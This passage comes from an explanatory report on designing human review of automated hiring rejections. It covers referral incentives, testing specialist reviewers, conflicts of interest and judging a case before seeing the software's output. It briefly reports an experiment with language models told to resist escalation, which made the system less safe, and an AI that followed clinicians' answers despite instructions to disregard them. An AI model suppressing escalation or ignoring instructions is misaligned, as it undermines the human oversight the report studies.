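In a ladder, the recruiter strongly influences the specialist's queue, and the recruiter's interests may differ from the company's. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a worker who can try to solve a customer's problem or refer it, and whose attempts are less likely to succeed on more complex problems.

In a simplified example, an attempt by the recruiter costs the company 10 and a specialist review costs 100, whether the case goes to the specialist directly or after a failed attempt. If s is the recruiter's chance of success, trying first is cheaper when 10 + (1 − s) × 100 < 100, so s only has to exceed 10 percent. If each failure also does 200 of harm to the applicant, the condition becomes 10 + (1 − s) × 300 < 100, and s has to exceed 70 percent. A company that ignores this harm will tell its recruiters to try cases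 with a success chance between 10 and 70 percent, which should go straight to a specialist.

The company can't order the right number of referrals, because only the recruiter sees how complex each case is and how well they can handle it. Shumsky and Pinker found that a bonus based only on referral rates doesn't always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to reward the number of customers served. Recruiters paid only for volume can refer any case that would take a long time, while those paid only to keep referrals down can hold on to cases they don't understand.

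Even the two bonuses together may not work in hiring. A recruiter could meet both targets by referring the most obvious errors, which they could have corrected themselves, and quickly confirming everything else. In the earlier comparison, referring the obvious errors left more mistakes than referring cases at random.

In an experiment resembling an extreme version of the incentive to avoid referrals, Kim and colleagues added models instructed to favour low-risk ratings and to resist escalation unless it was absolutely necessary. The more of these models they added, the less safe the system's answers became, although it held up better than two rival systems. Removing the lowest tier did more damage than removing either of the others, and giving the strongest model to the lowest tier worked almost as well as using it in every tier. The experiment tested language models, not employees with bonuses,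 but the results fit the view that tiered review depends heavily on the lowest-tier reviewers.

Workload changes referrals even when the incentives stay the same. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, studied a maternity hospital where midwives handled ordinary births and could refer women to physicians. As the midwives' workload rose from two standard deviations below average to two above, referral for a physician-led delivery became 14.2 percent more likely among women whose labour had been induced, a group with more complex needs. Over the same range, women whose labour had begun on its own became 28.8 percent less likely to receive an epidural, which takes staff time and is often optional.

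So pressure led staff to escalate more of the complex cases and provide less discretionary care in the simpler ones. The ward's workload affected these decisions about as much as leading clinical risk factors did. The study was observational, and recruiters' work differs from midwives', but a rushed recruiter might well send any awkward objection to the lawyer and skip the phone call that would have settled an easy one.

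The pressure is plausible in hiring. Staney notes that US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026 while hires fell to 5.4 million, and argues that when the same recruiting team has more vacancies to fill, it has less time for each shortlist. If a hiring surge produces more rejections, the recruiter and the lawyer will get busy together, and the recruiter will send up more borderline cases when each one delays the most people.

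Fixed triggers reduce this effect, because a rule that refers every unfamiliar job title works the same way on busy and quiet days. When the queue grows, the company can change the rule openly, for example by having the hiring manager make one decision for a batch of similar job titles, or by not referring forklift certificates for a week.

The company should not raise the bar in the same way for appeals. Ruth has the same right to a review however many other people appeal, and under Colorado's rules the 45 days keep running while her file waits. If appeals alone fill the lawyer's week, the company needs more hours from a lawyer or fewer wrong rejections.

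## Choosing specialists who correct errors

Most of the invented examples so far assume that specialists correct errors that the recruiter would leave in place. Studies of real specialists give mixed results, and job titles and years of experience don't reliably predict who reviews well. The evidence comes mainly from document review, passport checks, radiology and bail hearings, so it applies only indirectly to rejected job applicants.

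### Senior lawyers and disputed documents

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government research programme, tested software for finding them. In its 2009 exercise, two tiers of human reviewers produced the answers used to score the software.

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes how eleven teams searched emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, for documents matching seven requests. First-line assessors, mostly law students and staff at document-review firms, judged a sample. Any team that disagreed with a judgment could appeal in writing to the senior lawyer in charge of that request.

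*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a review in which assessors received 49,285 documents. Teams appealed 2,976 of the assessors' judgments, and senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of those (89 percent).

The senior lawyers' own view of each request defined the correct answer, so that rate doesn't show that they were better at the task. Teams could also spend ten hours or more asking a senior lawyer what counted as relevant, which helped them pick appeals that would succeed.

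Grossman and Cormack therefore reread a sample of the overturned judgments. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right about nearly 90 percent, clearly wrong about roughly 5 percent, and arguably right or wrong about the rest. They had expected most to be borderline. Their check wasn't fully independent, since Grossman had been one of the senior lawyers and Cormack had competed in the exercise.

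Many of the mistakes took no legal training to spot. One request was for anything about destroying documents, and a contract attorney marked as irrelevant an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another assessor seems to have looked for documents matching any of the seven requests instead of the assigned one. Teams appealed 61 percent of that assessor's documents, against an average of 8 percent for others on the same request. The TREC results are good evidence for giving disputed cases a careful second look, but weaker evidence that a senior lawyer has to do it.

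Wang (2011), in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, tested whether legal training helps people judge relevance. Four law students and four library-science students each judged 400 TREC documents, using the same written guidelines. The law students matched the official answers about 77 percent of the time, and the library students about 73 percent. Both groups found 65 percent of the relevant documents, but the law students were slightly better at dismissing irrelevant ones.

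With only eight people, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. The library students said the guidelines made up for their lack of legal knowledge. If the distribution company wrote similar guidelines on which job titles count as management, its recruiter might need the hiring manager less often.

### Passport officers and faces

The Australian Passport Office has a tiered system much like the hiring company's. When someone applies for a passport, software searches existing passport photos for similar faces, in case the applicant already holds a passport under another name. Review staff check the results as one of many duties and refer suspected fraud to specialist facial examiners.

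In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave the same test to both tiers and to 48 untrained students and members of the public. Each person saw an applicant's photo and eight similar faces that the software had picked. They had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, was the applicant.

| Group | People tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
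| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |

The specialist examiners were clearly better than the review staff, who did no better than untrained people. The examiners' advantage came from picking the wrong face less often. When the applicant's face was among the eight, they were as likely as anyone else to say it wasn't there. A tier of examiners would therefore protect innocent people from suspicion more than it would catch additional fraud, especially since examiners never see the matches that review staff overlook.

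Among the passport staff, individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent and were unrelated to years of employment. The office had no formal test for choosing examiners, so their advantage could have come from training, from working together, or from people with a talent for the work staying in the job.

A larger study also found wide differences in ability. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared the judgments of nearly 4,000 people with those of six face-recognition systems. People who scored higher on a standard test of face recognition matched the software's judgments at least 15 percent more often, according to University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

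This doesn't show that they would catch more of the software's mistakes. Someone who sees faces the way the software does may be fooled by the same lookalikes. To find out, researchers would have to test people on matches the software gets wrong. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi makes the more modest argument that organisations should measure how good a person is at the task, as they would for an AI model.

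### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

Experience seems to matter more in radiology. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, but misled inexperienced ones much more often. Each radiologist read 50 scans. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

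The least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points when the software's suggestion was right, but by nearly 26 points when it was wrong. An employer that assessed them only on cases the software got right would have seen little difference between them.

In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that very experienced readers are immune to the AI's errors, and those in Dratsch's experiment were not.

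Reviewers can recognise the right answer and still not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assigned breast scans to risk categories and then recommended what to do next. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they changed their recommendation to match the estimate. A recruiter could make a similar mistake by noting in the file that Ruth has eight years of experience and then confirming her rejection because the score is low.

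### Judges and managers who override software

A specialist who never disagrees with the software can't correct its errors, but one who disagrees often may introduce more errors than they correct. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Software estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention, but the judges could override it.

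The researchers compared each judge's results with those the software would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Without that condition, a strict judge would look skilled just for releasing fewer people. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

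Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random overrides would have. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 percent increase. The other 10 percent of judges beat the software. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

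Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar problem in hiring at 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations made worse hires. Angelova and colleagues cite this result as evidence that discretion can make decisions less accurate.

In both studies, the task was to predict how someone would behave, and the judges and managers chose when to disagree with the software. Ruth's hiring manager sees her file because she has pointed to a specific error by the software, and whether she set the rota is a question about the past. So the studies don't show that the manager will do worse than the software on her appeal, but they do show that a history of overriding software is not a qualification for reviewing appeals. Colorado's adopted rules nevertheless count a decision against the software as evidence of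 independent review.

### Why credentials and accuracy come apart

People improve with practice when they find out whether they were right, but passport officers rarely do. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*. The officers compared people standing in front of them with photos on a screen, and accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed someone else. On a standard face-matching test they scored 79.2 percent, about the same as the general population's 81.3 percent. They had done the job for more than eight years on average, but experience had no relationship to accuracy. White and colleagues suggest that the officers couldn't learn from their mistakes because they seldom heard about them.

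A radiologist may later see a biopsy result that shows whether a reading was correct, but a hiring manager gets feedback only about the people the company hired. A manager who has rejected floor coordinators for shift manager jobs for ten years has never seen one of them succeed or fail in that role, and may mistake those years of experience for evidence that the rejections were right.

Specialists also know things the software doesn't, which is a major reason to use them. The better and weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the software about equally often and for apparently similar defendants, but they differed in how they used information the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker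 judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

A hiring manager could misuse private knowledge in the same way, by letting the memory of a floor coordinator who was always late influence the decision on Ruth's appeal. Knowing that floor coordinators set the rota, however, is useful for deciding the appeal.

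Some reviewers know the right answer but have reasons not to give it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default and assume that departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker. A doctor, for instance, may fear the consequences of not following a recommended procedure. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found evidence of this among bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. One explanation is that a judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Even a well-qualified hiring manager has a similar reason to agree with the software if they must justify reversing its decisions but not confirming them.

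Even a capable, well-motivated specialist may not give the same answer twice. Grossman reconsidered ten TREC documents on which Cormack had disagreed with her or thought the answer arguable, without knowing how she had classified them before. She clearly repeated her earlier judgment on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These were the ten most doubtful documents in the sample for her topic, so the result is weak evidence of her accuracy on ordinary ones, but it is relevant to an appeals tier, which receives many doubtful cases.

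Barnett and Godjevac compared seven legal review teams that judged the same 28,000 documents and found that all seven agreed on only 43 percent. Unanimity among seven teams is a demanding standard, and pairs of teams agreed more often. But no team was clearly the best, so an employer would have had little basis for choosing among them by reputation.

### Testing reviewers on cases with known answers

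White and colleagues recommend selecting face-matching staff with tests that simulate their daily work. The distribution company could do the same with old applications, as long as it has established the correct answers without relying on the software or the people taking the test.

The company can easily check dates against employment records. For job titles, it can use applicants whose former employers have confirmed what they did. For legal questions, it can ask two outside employment lawyers to answer separately and keep only the questions on which they agree. This removes the hardest legal questions, so a high score would show that a lawyer knows settled law, but not how well they handle open questions.

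A test of predictions, such as whether an applicant will stay for two years, is much harder to build because the company knows the answer only for people it hired. A test built from their files would leave out the applicants most like those who appeal.

The test should resemble the job as closely as possible. Each candidate should see the original file, the applicant's objection and the software's score, and have the usual time to decide. Many of the scores should be wrong, since the mammogram experiment showed that little can be learned from cases where the software is right. The company should mark the final decision as well as the reasoning, because the radiology residents often got the category right and the recommendation wrong. It can also include a few cases twice, weeks apart and with the names changed, to check for consistency.

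Recruiters should take the same test, because a hiring manager's score of 85 percent is no reason to refer cases to that manager if the recruiter also scores 85 percent.

The total score can hide the differences that matter most. Suppose two hiring managers each review 30 wrong rejections and 30 correct ones. The last two rows of the table apply their results to the earlier example of 1,000 contested rejections, 200 of them wrong, where a wrongful confirmation costs 2,000 and a wrongful reversal costs 100. (All figures are invented.)

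| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections corrected | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Correct rejections wrongly reversed | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total score | 85% | 85% |
| Expected errors in 1,000 contested cases | 180 | 60 |
| Expected harm from those errors | 56,000 | 120,000 |

Manager A makes three times as many errors as Manager B, because most contested rejections are correct and A reverses a fifth of them. But most of A's errors only waste an interview. B leaves 60 people wrongly rejected, compared with A's 20, and does more than twice as much harm. A company that used these estimates of harm would therefore appoint A, though it would appoint B if it cared only about the number of errors.

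Thirty cases of each kind are barely enough to tell reviewers A and B apart. Reviewer A's correction rate for wrong rejections was 20 percentage points higher than B's, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 20 points. With 100 cases of each kind, it would be about 11 points. Reviewer B made no wrongful reversals in 30 cases, but B's true rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

If the company tests a dozen people and appoints the highest scorer, some of that score is probably luck, so it should retest that person on new cases. Face-matching ability is fairly stable across repeated tests, but the ability to review job applications may be less stable because it depends on knowledge of particular jobs and laws that change.

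No test can fully reproduce the pressures of the job, because candidates know the examiner wants them to find errors. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into passport officers' ordinary work. The hiring company could similarly put an old application with a known error into the hiring manager's queue, as long as the extra work doesn't delay a real applicant.

### When the hiring manager wrote the criteria

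A reviewer can pass the test and still be the wrong person for a case. Suppose the reviewer is the hiring manager, who wrote the requirement for five years' management experience and told the vendor not to count coordinators. The manager would then have to admit a mistake to uphold Ruth's objection. If the manager already has a favourite for the vacancy, accepting Ruth's experience would also give that candidate a competitor.

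The problem remains even when the reviewer is honest. A manager who sincerely believes that coordinators aren't managers will read Ruth's file with the same belief that led to the rejection.

A manager from another warehouse who has supervised floor coordinators would avoid both difficulties, provided that person doesn't report to the original manager. The original manager can still explain what the job involves, preferably in writing and before seeing Ruth's file. After listing the rota and discipline as a shift manager's main duties, the original manager would find it harder to decide that they don't count.

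The conflict is weaker if Ruth accepts the definition of a manager and argues only that her work meets it. The person who wrote a rule is sometimes the best judge of what it was meant to cover. But this manager specifically excluded coordinators, so someone else should decide whether that exclusion makes sense.

### When the employer's lawyer decides

An in-house lawyer's client is the company. This usually doesn't stop the lawyer from reaching the right answer for Ruth, because an employer that unlawfully penalises employees for being ill is better off if its lawyer tells it to stop.

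The company's interests diverge from the applicants' when a correct decision for Ruth would help other people sue. If the software lowered hundreds of applicants' scores for gaps caused by illness, a written finding that this was unlawful could become evidence in all their cases. A lawyer protecting the company might prefer to resolve Ruth's case by giving her an interview and to write as little as possible about the rule, which would leave the other applicants' scores uncorrected.

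Lawyers are used to combining the two roles. In the TREC exercise, the senior lawyers played attorneys representing a client, and Hedin and colleagues told them to consider "legal strategy and tactics" as well as whether a document was relevant. That is normal when a company responds to an opponent's request, but a reviewer who considers the company's legal strategy is no longer deciding only whether Ruth is right.

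Legal privilege creates a second difficulty. It generally lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret if they were made to obtain legal advice. If the lawyer's review of Ruth's case is privileged, the company may have to give up some of that protection to show her or a regulator how the lawyer reached the decision. But if the lawyer is really deciding whom to interview, a court may treat that as a business decision and find that privilege doesn't apply. The details vary by country, so a company should find out which rule applies to its files before a dispute arises.

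Privilege usually protects communications, not the underlying facts. The vendor's record showing that a gap lowered Ruth's score doesn't become privileged just because the company forwarded it to a lawyer. The company should keep such records in the ordinary review file, separate from any legal advice about them.

The best arrangement uses two lawyers. An outside employment lawyer decides whether the company may count the gap and writes reasons that Ruth can read. Another lawyer advises the company in confidence about its exposure to claims. The outside lawyer still wants to be hired again, so the company should pay a fixed fee whatever the result and agree in advance on a term of a year or more. The company should also tell Ruth plainly that neither lawyer represents her.

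A cheaper option is for the in-house lawyer to advise a senior human resources manager, who then makes and explains the decision. This keeps the legal advice separate from the record of the decision. But the manager may be unable to judge the advice and may just adopt it, in which case the lawyer has effectively decided the case.

### Less specialised review in UK immigration

The United Kingdom has tried replacing independent specialists with internal reviewers on a large scale. Before the Immigration Act 2014, many people whom the Home Office refused permission to work or study could appeal to a tribunal, where an independent judge with experience of immigration law heard the case. The Act replaced many of those appeals with the right to ask for an administrative review, in which a different Home Office employee looked for mistakes by the original caseworker.

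The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's immigration work, reported on the new system in 2016. The inspectorate found that reviewers could do significantly better at identifying and correcting caseworkers' errors, and at explaining their decisions to applicants. Applicants also succeeded much less often than they had at the tribunal.

This fits the idea that less specialised reviewers correct fewer errors, but the lower success rate doesn't prove it, because the reform also removed the reviewer's independence and the oral hearing, and narrowed the grounds on which an applicant could win. A tribunal might allow an appeal because of testimony the caseworker never heard, which an internal reviewer looking for caseworker error would not have considered. The inspectorate's criticism of the reviews is better evidence, although it doesn't show how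 much of the problem came from a lack of expertise. Officials also made most of the original decisions, so the episode is weak evidence of how well either kind of reviewer corrects decisions made by software.

Tribunal judges may also be poorly prepared for that task. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) identifies an "expertise gap" in the bodies that review automated decisions by the British government, along with a lack of transparency and gaps in regulation. A judge who knew exactly when an employer may hold illness against an applicant could still need an expert to explain how the software had used Ruth's employment gap.

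### Matching Ruth's disputes to reviewers

To choose a reviewer, the company can first identify what evidence would show the decision was wrong. It then looks for people who have recognised such evidence in tests, and rules out anyone who made the disputed choice or stands to lose from reversing it. If the recruiter is still on the list and did about as well in the tests as the others, the case doesn't need a specialist.

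| Dispute | Reviewer | Test with known answers | Who should not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data: the software misread a date | Recruiter | Résumés with planted date errors and misleading scores | A recruiter whose bonus depends on closing files quickly |
| Faulty system: it misreads two-column résumés | The company's technical staff or an outside tester | A copy of the software with planted faults | The vendor's engineer alone |
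| Missing circumstances: a coordinator did a manager's work | A hiring manager from another warehouse | Past applicants whose former employers confirmed their duties | The manager who excluded coordinators |
| Disputed rule: a gap caused by illness lowers the score | An outside employment lawyer | Questions on which two other lawyers agreed | The lawyer who would defend the company against Ruth |

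The vendor's engineer probably understands the software better than anyone at the company, and should help look for the fault. But a vendor that admits its software misreads two-column résumés may face complaints from its other customers, so someone else should choose the test résumés and check the results.

A small employer may have only one hiring manager, who wrote the criteria, and one lawyer, who would defend the company in court. It could pay an outside recruiter with warehouse experience to decide the occasional dispute about job titles, and a lawyer from another firm to decide the occasional legal one.

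Not every reviewer needs the whole file. The manager from the other warehouse needs to know what Ruth did as a floor coordinator, but not why she stopped working. The lawyer can tell the recruiter to disregard the gap without giving the reason, so the manager who interviews Ruth doesn't have to learn that she had cancer.

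## Conducting the specialist's review

Even a well-chosen specialist can do a poor review if the file is incomplete or the software's answer appears first. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for AI language models and found that authors often call for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. A deployer can settle these points in a written procedure before any case arrives.

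A workable order is to hold the outcome, assemble the file, invite the applicant's evidence, form a view, look at the software's output, decide, give reasons and record the review.

### Holding the outcome and assembling the file

If the company fills the shift manager's job while Ruth waits, winning her appeal won't help her much. In a comment on Colorado's draft rules, Kerry Thornhill proposed protecting people from avoidable harm during a review (summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, 2026). But keeping the job open leaves the warehouse short of a manager and makes other applicants wait. The company can usually compromise by holding an interview slot instead of the job.

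The company could also skip the review and interview Ruth. In the earlier example, a wasted interview costs 100, the same as a specialist's review. Interviewing her would be quick and fair to her, but the company wouldn't learn why the software rejected her, and the software would reject the next floor coordinator too.

The recruiter then assembles the original résumé, the job posting and Ruth's objection, and puts the software's score and their own conclusion in a separate folder for the specialist to open later. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need, so the hiring manager's copy should omit Ruth's illness. Because a recruiter could leave out an awkward document, Ruth should receive a list of the contents and be able to add to them.

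### Inviting the applicant's evidence

Ruth can't send useful evidence until she knows what she has to answer. In Thornhill's example, an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says it recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, the applicant can challenge the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion.

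The company should therefore tell Ruth that its software doesn't count floor coordinators as managers, and ask who reported to her, who set the rota and who handled discipline. She sends an old rota, two notes of disciplinary meetings with the names removed, a colleague's letter and her former supervisor's phone number.

Asking for evidence adds days to the review and favours people who write well or keep old paperwork. A phone call reduces that advantage. The specialist should not treat a missing document as proof that something didn't happen.

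### Fresh review or deference

A specialist who defers to the first tier asks only whether the recruiter's decision was reasonable. This is quicker, and it prevents the specialist from replacing one reasonable opinion with another. It also makes sense when the recruiter had better evidence, such as a long conversation with a former employer.

However, deference leaves in place any mistake that looks reasonable, and the company is paying for a specialist because the recruiter may not recognise such mistakes. The recruiter referred the question of Ruth's job title without answering it, so the manager has no answer to defer to. The manager should decide that question afresh but can accept findings that nobody disputes, such as the corrected date.

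Hiding the earlier decision from the specialist helps keep a fresh review independent. If the company has to show it, perhaps because the recruiter's notes contain evidence, it should say whether a person or software made the decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that another radiologist or an AI system had already marked. Telling them whether the marks came from a radiologist or the AI raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

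The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn the AI's first reading as a colleague's when the two were equally wrong. Many of the AI's mistakes were false alarms, and some kinds were easy to dismiss, so people may be less sceptical of software whose mistakes are harder to see. The result also suggests that specialists may defer too much to a recruiter, a risk that warnings about automation bias don't cover.

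### Judging before seeing the software's output

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt people's automatic agreement with a machine, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In an experiment with 199 people, Gajos and colleagues (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that three such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) had trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Some recorded their choices before seeing an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

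When the recommendations were misleading, the trainees who judged first matched an expert panel's answer 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for the others. When the recommendations were good, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If Yan's estimates are accurate, judging first raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the software is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the software is right, so it improves accuracy overall if the software is wrong in more than about 6 percent of cases. But the margin of error includes a loss of roughly 12 points when the software is right. With a loss that large, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the software were wrong in more than about 43 percent of cases.

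Specialists therefore have a stronger reason than recruiters to judge first. In the earlier example, the software was wrong in 20 percent of all contested rejections but in 48 percent (120 of 250) of those that reached a specialist.

In one medical trial, the AI was usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 percent when they saw it second, and 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did about as well as either group that used it, so being influenced by it usually helped.

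Having the reviewer judge a case before seeing the software's answer doesn't catch mistakes they both make. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. In one version, participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were about as accurate overall as when the AI's answer appeared beside the photos.

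When they decided before seeing the AI's advice, they accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 percent when they saw the advice immediately. But in another 1.9 percent, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no warning appeared. If Ruth's manager also thinks coordinators aren't managers, agreement with the software is no reason to close the file, and the manager still has to account for the rota and the disciplinary notes.

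Forcing designs also fail sometimes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Gajos and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy it benefited more from forcing designs.

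Experiments on students and online volunteers may exaggerate automation bias among specialists. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports much weaker bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. But wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

On balance, the specialist should judge the case before seeing the automated decision. This probably adds little time. Clinicians in Everett's trial took about a minute longer per case when they saw the AI's output second, and even that difference could be due to chance. Judging first may also make the decision easier to accept. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, patients' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when doctors looked at its output only after making their own assessment.

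### Opening the second folder

The manager writes that all eight of Ruth's years count, then opens the folder with the score. The output could reveal something the manager missed, and it may also show what went wrong. Here it includes the vendor's list of management titles, which omits "floor coordinator". The omission explains the low score but is not evidence of what Ruth did at work.

A reviewer who changes their mind at this point should write down which fact changed it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed their classification because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A low score isn't a new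 fact about Ruth, so it alone shouldn't change the manager's view.

### One specialist or two

A second specialist who works independently can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose two specialists review each of the 250 referred cases without conferring, and a third decides the cases where they disagree. If their errors are unrelated, they will miss about 3 of the 120 wrong rejections instead of 12, and wrongly reverse almost none of the correct rejections instead of 2.6. The extra reviews would cost about 27,700, or 2,500 per error avoided.

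In the earlier example, the harm of a wrongful confirmation was set at 2,000, so this isn't worth doing for an ordinary rejection, but it could be for a dismissal or the loss of a home. The estimate is also optimistic, because two managers at the same company are likely to share some assumptions about job titles.

A cheaper method treats the AI as one of the two reviewers. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if the two disagree. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this method with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They suggest using senior experts as the second person, since most cases never reach that stage.

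Using 10 existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos, they calculated that this method was more accurate on every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases.

The AI in those datasets was right 77 percent of the time. The method did 10.4 points better than the usual arrangement when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong, so its advantage disappears if the AI is wrong in more than about 47 percent of cases. In the example, 48 percent of the rejections that reach a specialist are wrong. The method may suit the original decision, but the software shouldn't get a vote in the specialist's review.

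### Whether AI may help

AI could search a long file, find a contradiction or suggest a question the specialist hasn't considered. It can help even when it is used second, as in Everett's trial. But a summary influences what the specialist notices, and one that shortened Ruth's job to "coordinator, eight years" would leave out what matters.

The reviewer can also influence the AI. When the clinicians gave Everett's system their answers along with the case, its list included all three of their diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it worked alone. The AI sometimes followed their answers even when the researchers had told it to disregard them. A specialist who wants independent criticism should therefore give the AI the evidence without their own opinion.

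Colorado's rules bar AI from assisting in the review. Elsewhere, a reasonable compromise is for specialists to use AI only after recording their own initial view, to use a different system from the one that made the contested decision, and to check all of its output against the original documents.

### Deciding and giving reasons

Confirming a rejection should take as much work as reversing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

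The reasons should answer the evidence that the applicant sent. The manager might write to Ruth:

> You asked us to reconsider our finding that you lack five years' experience running a team. I have decided that you meet this requirement. I manage a different warehouse and took no part in the original decision. You sent a rota you drew up for eleven people and notes of two disciplinary meetings you led. Your former supervisor told me that you did this work throughout your eight years there. Our shift managers have the same duties, so I have counted all eight years. Your colleague wrote that you are reliable but didn't describe your duties, so I gave the letter little weight. Our software gave you a low score partly because its list of management titles omits floor coordinators. I looked at the score after reaching my own view, and it gave me no reason to change my mind. A lawyer from outside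 the company is considering your question about the employment gap and will write to you within ten days. We are holding an interview place for you until then.

A refusal would need the same detail. The reviewer might explain that, according to Ruth's supervisor, someone else drew up the rotas and Ruth only handed them out. Ruth could then challenge that account, whereas "A floor coordinator is not a manager" only restates the rule she is disputing.

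The lawyer should say in the letter that the gap lowered her score, whether the company may legally count it, and what the recruiter must now do.

Companies have some reason to prefer short, standard letters, which are cheaper, more consistent and less useful to someone preparing a lawsuit. But a standard letter could go out without anyone reading Ruth's rota. Writing about the rota also makes it harder for the manager to ignore.

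### Recording the review

The manager should record each step as it happens, because a first view written after seeing the score is no longer independent. Ruth's record might look like this:

| Entry | What the manager writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Did Ruth's work as a coordinator amount to running a team? |
| Evidence examined | Résumé, rota, disciplinary notes, colleague's letter, call to former supervisor |
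| First view | Yes, for all eight years |
| Output seen afterwards | Score below the cut-off; "floor coordinator" missing from the list of titles |
| Change of view | None |
| Decision | Experience requirement met |
| Time spent | 45 minutes, including the call |
| Follow-up | Ask the vendor who else the missing title affected |

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends in its online guidance *Human review* that companies log both the reviewer's decisions and the considerations behind them. It also advises having a way to re-review decisions in case a reviewer proves unreliable. That is possible only if the log includes confirmations as well as reversals.

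### How qualified review becomes a formality

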